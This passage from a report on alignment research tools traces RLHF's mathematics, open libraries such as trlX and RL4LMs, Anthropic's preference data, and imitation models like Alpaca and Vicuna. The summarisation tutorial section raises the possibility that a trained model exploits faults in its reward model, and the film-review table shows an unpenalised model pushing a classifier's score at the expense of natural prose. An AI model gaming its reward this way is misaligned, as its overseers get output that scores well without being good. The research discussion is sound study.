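which is 0 if a model always picks the same number and about 4.6 if it gives all 101 numbers an equal chance. Across four prompts, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the tuned ones. The interface did not return probabilities for every token, so the values were uncertain. The follow-up suggested that RLHF might preserve some variety because its penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

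Readers found problems with the follow-up as well. Its first version used davinci as the base model, but commenters pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were both built on a newer one, code-davinci-002. Many of janus's comparisons had also used davinci, so the models differed in their pretraining as well as their tuning. When the follow-up switched to code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 still showed the collapse on two of the prompts. Another commenter objected that next-token entropy can miss repetition in longer texts. In this commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 wrote far more uniform poems than text-davinci-002, whatever its entropy on single numbers. The follow-up's author agreed that the effect was hard to measure.

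Even with the correct labels, comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 could not isolate the effect of RLHF. Scale AI, which supplied human feedback to OpenAI, had both models summarise 60 Wikipedia introductions and found that text-davinci-003 wrote about 65% more. RLHF may have caused this, since labellers may prefer fuller answers. But OpenAI could also have changed the demonstrations or the mix of prompts, and outsiders could not check. One commenter on janus's correction concluded that a proper test would require training several models by different methods on known data.

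### Whether behavioural access was enough

Paid access was arguably sufficient for much of the research on refusals and helpfulness, because researchers can answer many questions about what an assistant does from its replies. Closed models were also the ones people used, so their faults mattered most. Michaelov and colleagues are generally critical of closed models, but accept their use in studies of how deployed systems affect people and as proof that some behaviour is possible. Researchers could also prompt InstructGPT without the expensive hardware needed to run an open model of GPT-3's size.

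The usual objections are cost, withdrawn models and irreproducible results. Cost is the weakest of these, because for a small study, paying by the prompt was almost certainly cheaper than running a model of similar size. Fees do rise with every prompt, however, which discourages large experiments, and Scheurer and colleagues' method needed 20 revisions for each summary.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI can withdraw a model. According to a comment on the 2023 follow-up, OpenAI was removing access to code-davinci-002, the base model in the follow-up's main comparison. OpenAI has since retired the original GPT-3 models too, and Michaelov and colleagues point out that nobody can now replicate the research done on them. A model can also change while its name stays the same. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between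 the March and June 2023 versions.

How much the loss of access to a model harms a study depends on what the study produced. The Inverse Scaling Prize produced datasets that anyone can run on a new model. Others can try Scheurer and colleagues' method on other models, but they cannot reproduce the 51% win rate. The work on mode collapse is harmed most, because it studied the behaviour of particular models that outsiders can no longer use.

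Michaelov and colleagues sort research by what it tries to establish:

| Aim | Closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a behaviour is possible | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed | Sufficient |
| Compare models | Only if, in addition, filters and hidden prompts can be ruled out as causes | Sufficient |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if, in addition, the provider releases more than text | Sufficient |
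| Explain behaviour from internal workings | Insufficient | Sometimes sufficient |

OpenAI's 2022 interface was better for research than most later ones because it returned token probabilities and, at least for the original GPT-3, let researchers query the language model directly instead of through a product.

Published research shows a similar division. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined 258 papers that needed a model's weights and 137 that used closed models. It identified eight broad ways of using a model. Five required weights, and two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, mostly did. Only prompting did not, and researchers did almost nothing else with closed models. Miller and colleagues chose the 258 papers because they needed weights, so the counts don't show what share of alignment questions prompting could answer.

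Open weights alone would not have prevented the mistake about text-davinci-002, because weights do not show how they were trained. If OpenAI had released the model, janus could have inspected its activations and still believed it was trained with RLHF. Researchers needed to run RLHF themselves, on a base model and data they knew, to find out what it does.

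## Open code and data for preference training in 2022

To run RLHF in 2022, researchers needed a base model, human comparisons of model responses, code, and enough GPUs. Reasonably good open base models were available. EleutherAI released GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, in 2022. The difficulty of obtaining the other items depended on what each training step involved.

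### From comparisons to a trained model

Labellers compare responses for the reward model instead of marking each one out of ten, because people use a marking scale in different ways and their marks are noisy, as Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a guide from December 2022, explains. The gap between the scores of two responses implies a probability that a labeller would prefer the first:

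σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 69%. The loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), is therefore −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the loss would have been −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training would have changed the scores more. Because the loss depends only on the difference, scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss, and the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary.

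In the reinforcement learning step, the code subtracts a penalty from each response's score when the model in training (π) departs from the starting model (π₀). The penalty is β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). If β is 0.1 and the response that scored 1.2 has a log-ratio of 3, the model in training is about 20 times as likely to give that response as the starting model was. The penalty is then 0.3 and the reward is 0.9. A plainer response with a score of 1.0 and a log-ratio of 0.5 would earn a higher reward, 0.95. The average log-ratio over the responses the model in training gives is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is 0 when they are identical.

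PPO then changes the weights to make well-rewarded responses more likely, in small steps. A value network estimates how much reward to expect at each point in a response, and the advantage, A, is how far the actual result exceeded that estimate. For each token, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update, and clip keeps ρ within the stated range. If ε is 0.2 and A is 0.5, raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 increases this quantity from 0.5 to 0.6, and raising it further adds nothing. One batch of responses therefore gives little incentive to change a token's probability by more than a fifth. After the update the model writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

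Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) found in *trlX* that generating responses could take up to ten times as long as training on them.

### Four sets of code

OpenAI published the first code for RLHF on language models in 2019 to accompany *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on four tasks. Continuing a text in a given style took about 5,000 human labels and summarisation took 60,000, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). OpenAI had asked the labellers only to check accuracy, and they preferred copied sentences, so the summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the source.

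OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences* release included the human labels and some trained models, but no code for collecting new labels. OpenAI tested the code only on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, using machines with eight graphics processors, and later archived it. The code did work, and Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* later matched its learning curves very closely on the style tasks. Anyone could therefore have studied reward models and penalties from 2019 onwards, though on a model far too weak to act as an assistant.

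Leandro von Werra reimplemented the method in the more widely used PyTorch, as a library called TRL. The library's early guide, *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)*, covers only PPO for GPT-2. Its main example trains GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to provide the reward. Louis Castricato, who later founded CarperAI, tried PPO in 2021. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, he recalled that TRL was by then buggy and abandoned, and that his own attempts at RLHF got "no traction whatsoever".

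Castricato and Alex Havrilla copied TRL's code, intending only to make it run across many processors and merge their changes back. They ended up rewriting it, and CarperAI released the result as trlX in October 2022. A group from the Allen Institute for AI, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and several universities published another library, RL4LMs, the same month.

| Code | Available | Models | Algorithms |
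|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code | 2019 | GPT-2, tested at 124 million parameters | PPO |
| TRL | By 2021 | GPT-2 | PPO |
| RL4LMs | October 2022 | Most text-writing models on Hugging Face, tested at 117 and 220 million parameters | PPO, TRPO, A2C, NLPO |
| trlX | October 2022 | Up to 33 billion parameters by December 2022 | PPO, ILQL |

TRPO and A2C are older algorithms related to PPO, and NLPO is the RL4LMs team's own variant of it. ILQL instead learns from a fixed set of texts that already have rewards, so the model doesn't have to generate text during training.

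For academics, memory savings mattered as much as the maximum model size. PPO keeps several networks in memory at once. CarperAI's library could freeze the model's lower layers so that the model being trained and its starting version shared them. On a simple sentiment task, Havrilla and colleagues found that they could freeze about half the layers without lowering the best reward, which saved nearly half the memory for the larger models. They could also use LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. By the time of their 2023 paper, the two methods together allowed RLHF on medium-sized models with one consumer graphics card.

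### Automatic rewards in place of human judges

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Sifa, Bauckhage and colleagues (2022), the RL4LMs team, asked whether reinforcement learning was practical for language tasks, since many researchers considered it too unstable. They noted that Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons were not public, so nobody could test a new method against InstructGPT's. To get around the shortage of human judgements, they used automatic measures as rewards on seven tasks. Most of these measures count the overlap between the model's text and a human-written reference.

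The film-review task shows what the penalty does. GPT-2 is given the start of a review and must continue it as positively as possible. A classifier scores the sentiment from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under an ordinary language model, so a high value suggests unnatural writing.

| Training | Positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| SFT | 0.539 | 35.5 |
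| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 |
| PPO without the KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |

Without the penalty, the model produced text that the classifier rated very highly but that read less naturally. The penalty kept the prose normal but removed most of the gain in the classifier's rating.

The team also used this task to test whether a fixed budget is better spent on judgements or demonstrations. When they trained the classifier on only a tenth of its labels, PPO still reached 0.598. Sifa and colleagues report that a learned reward gave better results than supervised training on five times as much data. Marking a review as positive or negative is much quicker than writing one, but judging an assistant's answer to a hard question takes longer than either.

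On the other six tasks, they used T5 with 220 million parameters. The table shows whether adding reinforcement learning after SFT improved on SFT alone, according to the automatic measures and the crowdworkers.

| Task | Better by automatic measures | Better according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a film review positively | Yes | Yes |
| Writing a sentence that uses given concepts | Yes | No |
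| Summarising a news article | Yes | Yes |
| Describing highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table | Yes | Yes |
| Translating English into German | Yes | Not tested |
| Answering questions about a story | Yes | Not tested |
| Replying in a conversation | No | No |

The best-known result comes from the Wikipedia table task, ToTTo. The 220-million-parameter T5, trained with SFT and then NLPO, beat every model on the public leaderboard, including supervised models with 3 billion parameters or more. Sifa and colleagues took this as a sign that reinforcement learning makes good use of a small model. However, ToTTo is one narrow task, and their model had trained directly on the sort of overlap measure used to score it, so the result is weak evidence about whether a small model could become a good assistant.

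The combined training did not help with conversation, which is the closest of the seven tasks to what an assistant does. A plausible reason is that many different replies can be good, so overlap with one reference reply is a poor measure of quality.

The team also ran the full procedure once with real human preferences, on the task of writing a sentence from given concepts. Crowdworkers compared 417 pairs of sentences, with three people judging each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on the majority choices, used it for reinforcement learning, and asked people to compare the resulting model's output with that of a model trained on an automatic measure. People preferred the model trained on human judgements 682 times and the other 587 times, or about 54% to 46%. The margin is small, and the original judges had not agreed very well. But people had seen no benefit from the automatic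 rewards on this task, and a few hundred human comparisons were enough to produce one. A mainly academic group had carried out every step of RLHF a month before ChatGPT, without an assistant to start from.

### Reproducing OpenAI's summariser with GPT-J

CarperAI tried the procedure on a much larger model, GPT-J. It set out to repeat OpenAI's second and better study of summarisation, published with its data in 2020. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial from January 2023, goes through the code.

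The first dataset contains 129,722 Reddit posts with the summaries their authors wrote, of which 116,722 are for training. The second contains pairs of summaries of the same post with a labeller's choice between them, 92,858 for training and 83,797 for testing. GPT-J was first trained to imitate the authors' summaries. A copy of this model, with a new output layer that produces a score, became the reward model, and another copy was trained with PPO.

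The formulas leave several choices open. Because the scores have no natural zero, the code subtracts the score of the author's summary from that of the model's summary, so a positive reward means that the reward model scored the model's summary higher. GPT-J produces a score at every token. The code averages the loss over all the tokens after the two summaries first differ, but the reward in PPO is only the score at the last token. One reader asked in the comments why the two steps did not match.

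The average reward rose during PPO, but the ROUGE score, which measures overlap with the authors' summaries, fell below that of the SFT model. OpenAI had seen the same pattern, and the tutorial argues that people may prefer a summary that differs from the author's. That is reasonable, but the same results would also appear if the model were exploiting faults in its reward model. Only human judges could tell the two apart, and the tutorial prints some sample summaries for readers to judge.

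Havrilla and colleagues published the missing test in December 2023. Annotators preferred summaries from their 6-billion- and 20-billion-parameter PPO models to those from SFT models of the same size more than 70% of the time. This showed that the procedure worked on open models with open data, but it was published a year after the code. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) claims to be the first open reproduction of the finding that the benefit grows with model size. It lists more than 20 implementation details that affect the outcome, so access to a library evidently did not mean that researchers knew how to use it.

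### One large dataset of human comparisons

In December 2022, Hugging Face counted one large preference dataset for a general language model, from Anthropic, and a couple of smaller ones for single tasks, such as OpenAI's summaries. By the tutorial's figures, however, OpenAI's summary dataset is slightly larger, with about 177,000 comparisons to Anthropic's roughly 161,000. The important difference is that Anthropic's data covers whatever people thought to ask an assistant.

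The guide said that a reward model usually required around 50,000 comparisons. Its writers thought this was cheaper than employing people to write good demonstrations, but probably still too expensive for an academic lab. They were well placed to judge, since they included developers of both TRL and trlX (Lambert, von Werra, Castricato and Havrilla).

Collecting 50,000 comparisons would probably have been too expensive for a doctoral student but affordable with a large grant. The RL4LMs team paid crowdworkers at least $15 an hour. At $15 an hour, if each comparison takes two minutes, the labor would cost $25,000 with one judge per comparison and $75,000 with three. Comparing conversations with an assistant would take longer, and screening and supervising the workers would add to the cost. The total might approach $100,000, the bottom of Lambert's later range.

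Anthropic's data is simple to use because each line holds two versions of a conversation, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The helpfulness comparisons came in three batches. The first used responses from 52-billion-parameter models that Anthropic had trained by context distillation to behave as if they still had its assistant prompt. For the second, a model usually wrote 16 responses and an early preference model selected the best. Anthropic collected the third while repeatedly retraining its models as new comparisons arrived. It collected harmlessness comparisons only on the context-distilled models. In the Interconnects interview, Lambert estimated that about three-quarters of the data concerned helpfulness and a quarter harmlessness.

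Havrilla and colleagues, an outside group, later trained open base models of 160 million to 20 billion parameters on the helpfulness comparisons from the first two batches. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses (SFT), trained a GPT-J reward model that picked the chosen response 72% of the time on new examples, and ran PPO. At every size, people preferred the PPO model to the SFT model at least 60% of the time. ILQL did about as well with much less computing power. With LoRA, the 20-billion-parameter model reached its best reward under ILQL in 28 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7.5 GPU-hours.

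Ouyang and colleagues had reported that InstructGPT's training lowered its scores on some standard benchmarks, a drop often called the alignment tax. Havrilla and colleagues' experiments also separated the stages by running PPO on some base models without SFT. These are their results for GPT-NeoX-20B on predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), trivia questions (TriviaQA) and easy science questions (ARC Easy).

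| Version of GPT-NeoX-20B | LAMBADA | TriviaQA | ARC Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.0% | 25.9% | 72.3% |
| SFT | 50.5% | 4.1% | 66.4% |
| SFT, then PPO | 52.9% | 3.7% | 66.6% |
| PPO without SFT | 61.8% | 22.7% | 73.1% |

Most of the drop in benchmark scores appears after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and PPO adds little to it, so Havrilla and colleagues concluded that SFT is the main cause. PPO alone still lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's LAMBADA score by about 10 points. Their main human evaluation left out the models that had skipped SFT, and those models may have kept their scores partly because their behaviour had changed less.

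This research on preference training needed no open assistant, because the base model and the comparisons were both available in 2022. The researchers did use text-davinci-003, which was not available until the last days of November, to write some extra prompts for PPO, but they could have found other prompts.

They did not study refusals. They used only the helpfulness data, and told their annotators to ignore harmfulness when choosing the more helpful response, even if the user had asked for something harmful. The harmlessness comparisons were also publicly available. In 2022, a group could have trained a reward model on them, used it to train GPT-J to decline harmful requests, and measured how many harmless requests the model then declined. The group could have directly studied how preference training creates refusals, with access to the weights at every stage.

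Anthropic's data had a drawback that code could not fix. It compared responses from Anthropic's own models, which were larger than any of these open ones. Small open models make different mistakes, such as repeating themselves or losing track of the topic, and a reward model trained on few examples of such mistakes may not penalise them. Anthropic dealt with the problem by collecting new comparisons as its models changed. Hugging Face's guide points out that this requires a steady supply of users, which academics did not have.

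### CarperAI's planned open assistant

In October 2022, CarperAI complained about closed models and announced a joint plan to build an open one. EleutherAI and the startup Multi would train a new base model, Scale AI and the startup Humanloop would help collect human feedback, and Hugging Face would host the result. Habib wrote in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT* that the model would have 70 billion parameters and that the partners would train it from scratch on Stability AI's supercomputer. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, supported EleutherAI. It had revealed $101 million in new funding two days before CarperAI's announcement, according to TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models*.

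CarperAI said it wanted to let academics, independent researchers and startups do science on a state-of-the-art model. It also said that RLHF dramatically reduces risks such as misinformation and social bias, and called its project the first attempt to create an open model trained with RLHF. The project was not strictly the first, because OpenAI had released small models trained with RLHF in 2019, although none of them was an assistant.

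The partners do not seem to have released the 70-billion-parameter model. CarperAI's Hugging Face page does not list it among the models updated since the end of 2022. The page does list the GPT-J summariser and its reward model, several code-editing models, and StableVicuna, a 13-billion-parameter assistant. The European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* credits that assistant to CarperAI.

StableVicuna came out in April 2023, and Stability AI called it the first large-scale open chatbot trained with RLHF. It was a much smaller project than the original plan. CarperAI started from Vicuna, which others had made from Meta's LLaMA, and fine-tuned it on three sets of conversations and instructions, two of which consisted of responses from OpenAI's models. It trained the reward model on Anthropic's comparisons, plus 348,718 preferences from online discussions and 7,213 from Open Assistant,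 a volunteer project. CarperAI published only the difference between its weights and LLaMA's, so users had to apply to Meta for the LLaMA weights.

The difficulty of running PPO on large models may have been one reason for the change. Castricato recalled that models of 70 billion parameters and more took about 100 graphics processors and an "insane" number of tricks. One program trained the model and another generated its responses, and he did not think the team ever found an efficient way to copy the changing weights from the first to the second. LLaMA probably mattered as well, because once Meta had made a strong base model available to researchers, there was less reason to spend months training another.

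### Code, comparisons and computing power

Havrilla and colleagues wrote that a lack of open training frameworks and datasets had limited academic study of RLHF. They were presenting a framework, so they had some interest in saying that frameworks were lacking, but the history supports them on that point. Until October 2022, an academic who wanted to train a model of more than about a billion parameters with PPO had to write much of the software, and Castricato's experience with TRL shows how discouraging that could be. After that, the software existed, though users still had to learn its quirks.

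A starting model was easier to find. Havrilla and colleagues turned base models into adequate starting points by fine-tuning them on the preferred responses in Anthropic's comparisons, and their models with at least 6 billion parameters didn't need even that fine-tuning. These results contradict Hugging Face's guide, which says that RLHF needs a model that already responds well to varied instructions, a requirement close to needing an open assistant. Flan-T5 was another option. CarperAI's guide to the trlX library, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, gives the 11-billion-parameter version as an example of a model the library can train.

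Scarce computing power limited the size of experiments more than it prevented them. Havrilla and colleagues could train models of up to 20 billion parameters on a single machine with several processors, which some universities owned. The need for repeated runs was a greater burden. Castricato advised starting as many as 300 PPO runs, stopping nearly all of them after a few steps, and keeping the best three. Few academic groups could do this with a model the size of GPT-J, although ILQL gave them an alternative that required less computing power.

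There is also some evidence that few people were trying. Castricato recalled that interest in trlX grew sharply after ChatGPT's release, and that many of the newcomers wanted help with models of around 400 million parameters. They could already have trained models of that size with RL4LMs or, with some effort, by adapting OpenAI's 2019 code. However, trlX had been public for only about six weeks before ChatGPT, so its early numbers are not a fair measure of interest. Castricato also recalled finding no interest in RLHF in 2021, which is better evidence but relies on one person's memory.

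By the end of 2022, then, new human comparisons were the scarce resource. Existing comparisons were enough to study the training itself, such as how strong the penalty should be, which algorithm works best, or how much data a reward model needs. Havrilla and colleagues measured the effect of more data on their own reward model, whose accuracy rose by roughly 1.8 percentage points for every 10,000 comparisons. DPO, a simpler method that appeared in 2023, also needed comparisons, and AlpacaFarm used language models to simulate the judges because human judges were so expensive. Existing comparisons were no use for questions about the judges. A group studying how labellers' instructions affect what a model refuses had to pay for new judgements, and would have had to even if OpenAI had published InstructGPT's weights.

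## Alpaca: an instruction-following model for under $600

On 13 March 2023, Taori and colleagues announced that Alpaca, which they made by supervised fine-tuning of Meta's LLaMA base model, behaved much like OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They skipped preference training, so they needed no new human comparisons. They wrote that a group with an academic budget faces two problems, finding a strong base model and finding good instruction data. LLaMA solved the first, and a method called self-instruct solved the second.

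### The base model

Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in versions with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said that few people could fully study large language models because training and running them takes so many resources, and that this had held back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. The complaint was about base models and did not mention assistants.

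*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team made small models stronger by training them on more text than was usually recommended. This takes longer, but people run a finished model many times, so a smaller model can be cheaper overall. The usual advice was to choose the model size that gives the best result for a fixed training budget, which meant about 200 billion tokens of text for a model with 10 billion parameters. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter version on a trillion tokens, all from public sources, and found that it was still improving at the end. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size, and it could run on a single graphics processor.

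LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, and Meta approved applications from researchers case by case. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article on LLaMA, somebody leaked the weights within a week, so people without Meta's approval could get them too.

### How self-instruct works

In the self-instruct method, published in December 2022, a language model writes its own instruction data. The researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington first wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. One seed task is to suggest a film to watch at the weekend and give a reason, and the example response is to watch *The Shawshank Redemption* because it is a story about hope and dignity.

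A program then gives GPT-3 a numbered list of eight instructions, six from the seed tasks and two that GPT-3 generated earlier, and leaves the ninth blank. GPT-3 continues the list, just as it responded to the Moon-landing request with more requests of the same kind. This tendency is a fault in an assistant, but here it produces new tasks.

GPT-3 then writes an example for each new instruction, again by imitating worked examples in its prompt. For most tasks it writes the input before the output. For classification tasks it writes the label first, because otherwise its inputs tended to fit only one label. For grammatical error detection, for instance, it usually wrote correct sentences. The program discards a new instruction if its wording overlaps too much with one already in the pool, or if it mentions something a language model can't handle, such as images.

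One task GPT-3 generated was to describe a favourite video game using only verbs. The input was *The Legend of Zelda* and the output was "Explore, fight, solve, upgrade, repeat". The whole process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples and cost about $600.

Much of this data was wrong. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. In one example, the instruction is "What is your salary?" and the output is Python code. Even so, GPT-3 tuned on the data came close to an early InstructGPT model, with most of the benefit coming from the first 16,000 or so instructions. The May 2023 revision of *Self-Instruct* also reports that GPT-3 did 10% better when tuned on a version of the data in which text-davinci-003 had rewritten all the outputs.

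### Alpaca's data, training and release

The Stanford team used the same 175 seed tasks but had text-davinci-003 write both the instructions and the responses. A copy of the team's documentation on Hugging Face lists the other changes, including a new prompt for generating 20 tasks at once to save money. *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the prompt, which contains three of the seed tasks and a list of requirements, such as varied verbs, realistic inputs, and outputs of under 100 words. The tasks should also be ones a language model can complete, which excludes requests such as setting an alarm.

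None of the requirements concerns harmful requests. The prompt specified only tasks to complete, with no requests to decline, so Alpaca probably had very few refusals to learn from. This fits the LaMini-LM test, in which Alpaca rejected none of the questions.

Generating 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight A100 graphics processors, which would cost less than $100 from most cloud providers. That is 24 processor-hours, compared with the 82,432 Meta had used to pretrain the same model. At the rate implied by Stanford's estimate, the pretraining would have cost up to about $340,000. The $600 covers only the last step, for a group that could get the results of the earlier ones from Meta and OpenAI. It excludes the pretraining and whatever OpenAI had spent on demonstrations and comparisons for text-davinci-003.

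Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited developing models that compete with OpenAI, and the team had "not designed adequate safety measures". It was unclear whether OpenAI's terms were legally enforceable. In the Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called such a restriction "a legal prospect that's never been tested".

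On the first day the team published the data, the code for generating it and an online demo, but not the weights, because it was still asking Meta for guidance. The demo filtered content with OpenAI's moderation service, so Alpaca's safety measures, like BlenderBot 3's, were outside the model. The team closed the demo on 21 March, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies. It later released the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, as Hugging Face's *Stanford Alpaca-7B* page explains, so users also needed the original LLaMA weights. Before that release, a researcher who wanted to train Alpaca further or look inside it had to repeat the fine-tuning, which was fairly easy because it cost so little.

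### The result of 90 to 89

The five student authors compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 on the 252 everyday requests in the self-instruct test set. They did not know which model had written which response. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

This is good evidence that a small tuned model could respond to short, everyday requests with answers that informed readers liked about as much as OpenAI's. An untuned LLaMA would have been unlikely to match them, since it often fails to follow instructions at all.

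With 179 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so Alpaca's true win rate on this test could be anywhere from 43% to 58%. The result therefore doesn't establish that the two models were equally good, even on this test. Ties may account for the other 73 requests, though the announcement doesn't mention any. The students also had an interest in the outcome, but the blinding limits how much that could have affected it.

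The test may also have been too easy. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of a later chatbot, argues that the best chatbots answer these requests so well that people struggle to tell them apart. The requests also suited Alpaca, because people from the same research group wrote both the test set and the seed tasks for its training data. The two sets share little wording, but they reflect similar ideas about what people want from a model.

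*How Far Can Camels Go?* found that a larger LLaMA trained on Alpaca's data did much worse against text-davinci-003. The Stanford prompt's 100-word limit may be part of the reason, since the judge in that test favoured long answers.

Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca seemed to state falsehoods more often than text-davinci-003, a weakness the score did not reflect. For example, it said Tanzania's capital was Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974. The test used single requests with a task to complete, so it also did not cover long conversations or refusals.

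### What a group could have done in 2022

Only one ingredient of the recipe was missing when 2022 ended.

| Ingredient | Available from | Earlier substitute |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | February 2023 | GPT-J (2021) or GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | Older InstructGPT models |
| Self-instruct method and seed tasks | December 2022 | A group's own prompt and seed tasks |

Researchers could have generated the data well before December. Self-instruct used the original GPT-3, which had been available through OpenAI's paid API for years, and a research group could write 175 seed tasks in a few days. *Unnatural Instructions*, from another team, generated similar data in 2022 by using text-davinci-002 to write new tasks, with examples from Super-NaturalInstructions.

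The harder question is how much LLaMA mattered. The table gives MMLU scores from Touvron and colleagues, with five worked examples in each prompt.

| Model | MMLU |
|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 33.6% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% |
| GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| LLaMA 13B | 46.9% |
| Flan-T5 11B | 55.1% |

On this measure, Alpaca's base model, LLaMA 7B, was barely ahead of an open model from 2022 and 20 points behind Flan-T5. But it seems to have been much better at recalling facts than GPT-NeoX-20B. It answered 50.0% of TriviaQA questions correctly, while the trlX team measured 25.9% for GPT-NeoX-20B, although the two groups may have run the test differently. LLaMA 7B was also about a third the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, which made it cheaper to tune.

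Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's authors, told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was "still a key bottleneck". Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, said that "the race was on" as soon as LLaMA came out. Alpaca's release 17 days later supports his account.

However, Databricks soon showed that Alpaca's data also made the older GPT-J follow requests. So a group could probably have made a rougher version of Alpaca during 2022, with more factual errors and perhaps less fluent writing. It would have been good enough for some research on how a model learns to comply with or refuse requests. The lack of LLaMA therefore explains why nobody matched Alpaca's quality in 2022, but it doesn't explain why nobody published a weaker model.

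Taori and colleagues complained that researchers had no accessible equivalent of text-davinci-003, a closed model. They built one, Alpaca, by training it on responses they had paid to generate with text-davinci-003.

### Vicuna and Koala

The best-known successor, Vicuna, appeared on 30 March 2023. LMSYS, a team from five universities including Berkeley and Stanford, fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT. These included follow-up questions and longer answers, which Alpaca's data lacked. The team raised the context length from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048 and trained the model only on the chatbot's side of each conversation.

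Training the 13-billion-parameter version took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300. The 7-billion-parameter version cost about $140. LMSYS cut costs by renting spare cloud capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice. It also didn't have to pay to generate the data, because ChatGPT's users had already produced it.

To evaluate Vicuna, the team used GPT-4 to write 80 questions in eight categories, such as role play, programming and estimation problems. GPT-4 then compared Vicuna's answer to each question with another model's and gave each answer a mark out of 10, so a model could score at most 800.

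| Other model | Its total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca 13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard (Google's chatbot) | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

In the last row, Vicuna's total is 92% of ChatGPT's, which the announcement's headline gave as 90% of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and the figure is easy to misread. The untuned LLaMA scored 74% of Vicuna's total by the same method, so even a model that often ignores instructions gets a fairly high percentage. Vicuna's total also varied by 66 points depending on which model it was compared with. A more informative result is that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

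The team later examined this kind of judging more carefully in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. GPT-4 is therefore a reasonable substitute for asking people which answer they prefer. Its judgments are weaker evidence of which answer is correct, and LMSYS had already noticed that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code.

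LMSYS released Vicuna's weights and code but had no plan to release the ShareGPT conversations used to train it. Outsiders could therefore inspect Vicuna more easily than the first version of Alpaca, but could not repeat Vicuna's training exactly. The team had done little to make Vicuna safe, although the conversations included some of ChatGPT's refusals for it to imitate.

A Berkeley group released Koala at about the same time. The European Open Source AI Index's *Koala* entry lists LLaMA 13B as the base model and describes the training data as freely available web conversations, chiefly with closed models such as ChatGPT. Koala's full title was "A Dialogue Model for Academic Research", and the licence limited the weights to that use. As with Alpaca, the group published only the difference between its weights and LLaMA's, according to Hugging Face's *Koala* page.

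### What imitation copied

The seven people who built Koala, one of these imitation models, and one colleague later wrote the main criticism of this approach. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023) concluded that weak base models were the main limit on open models.

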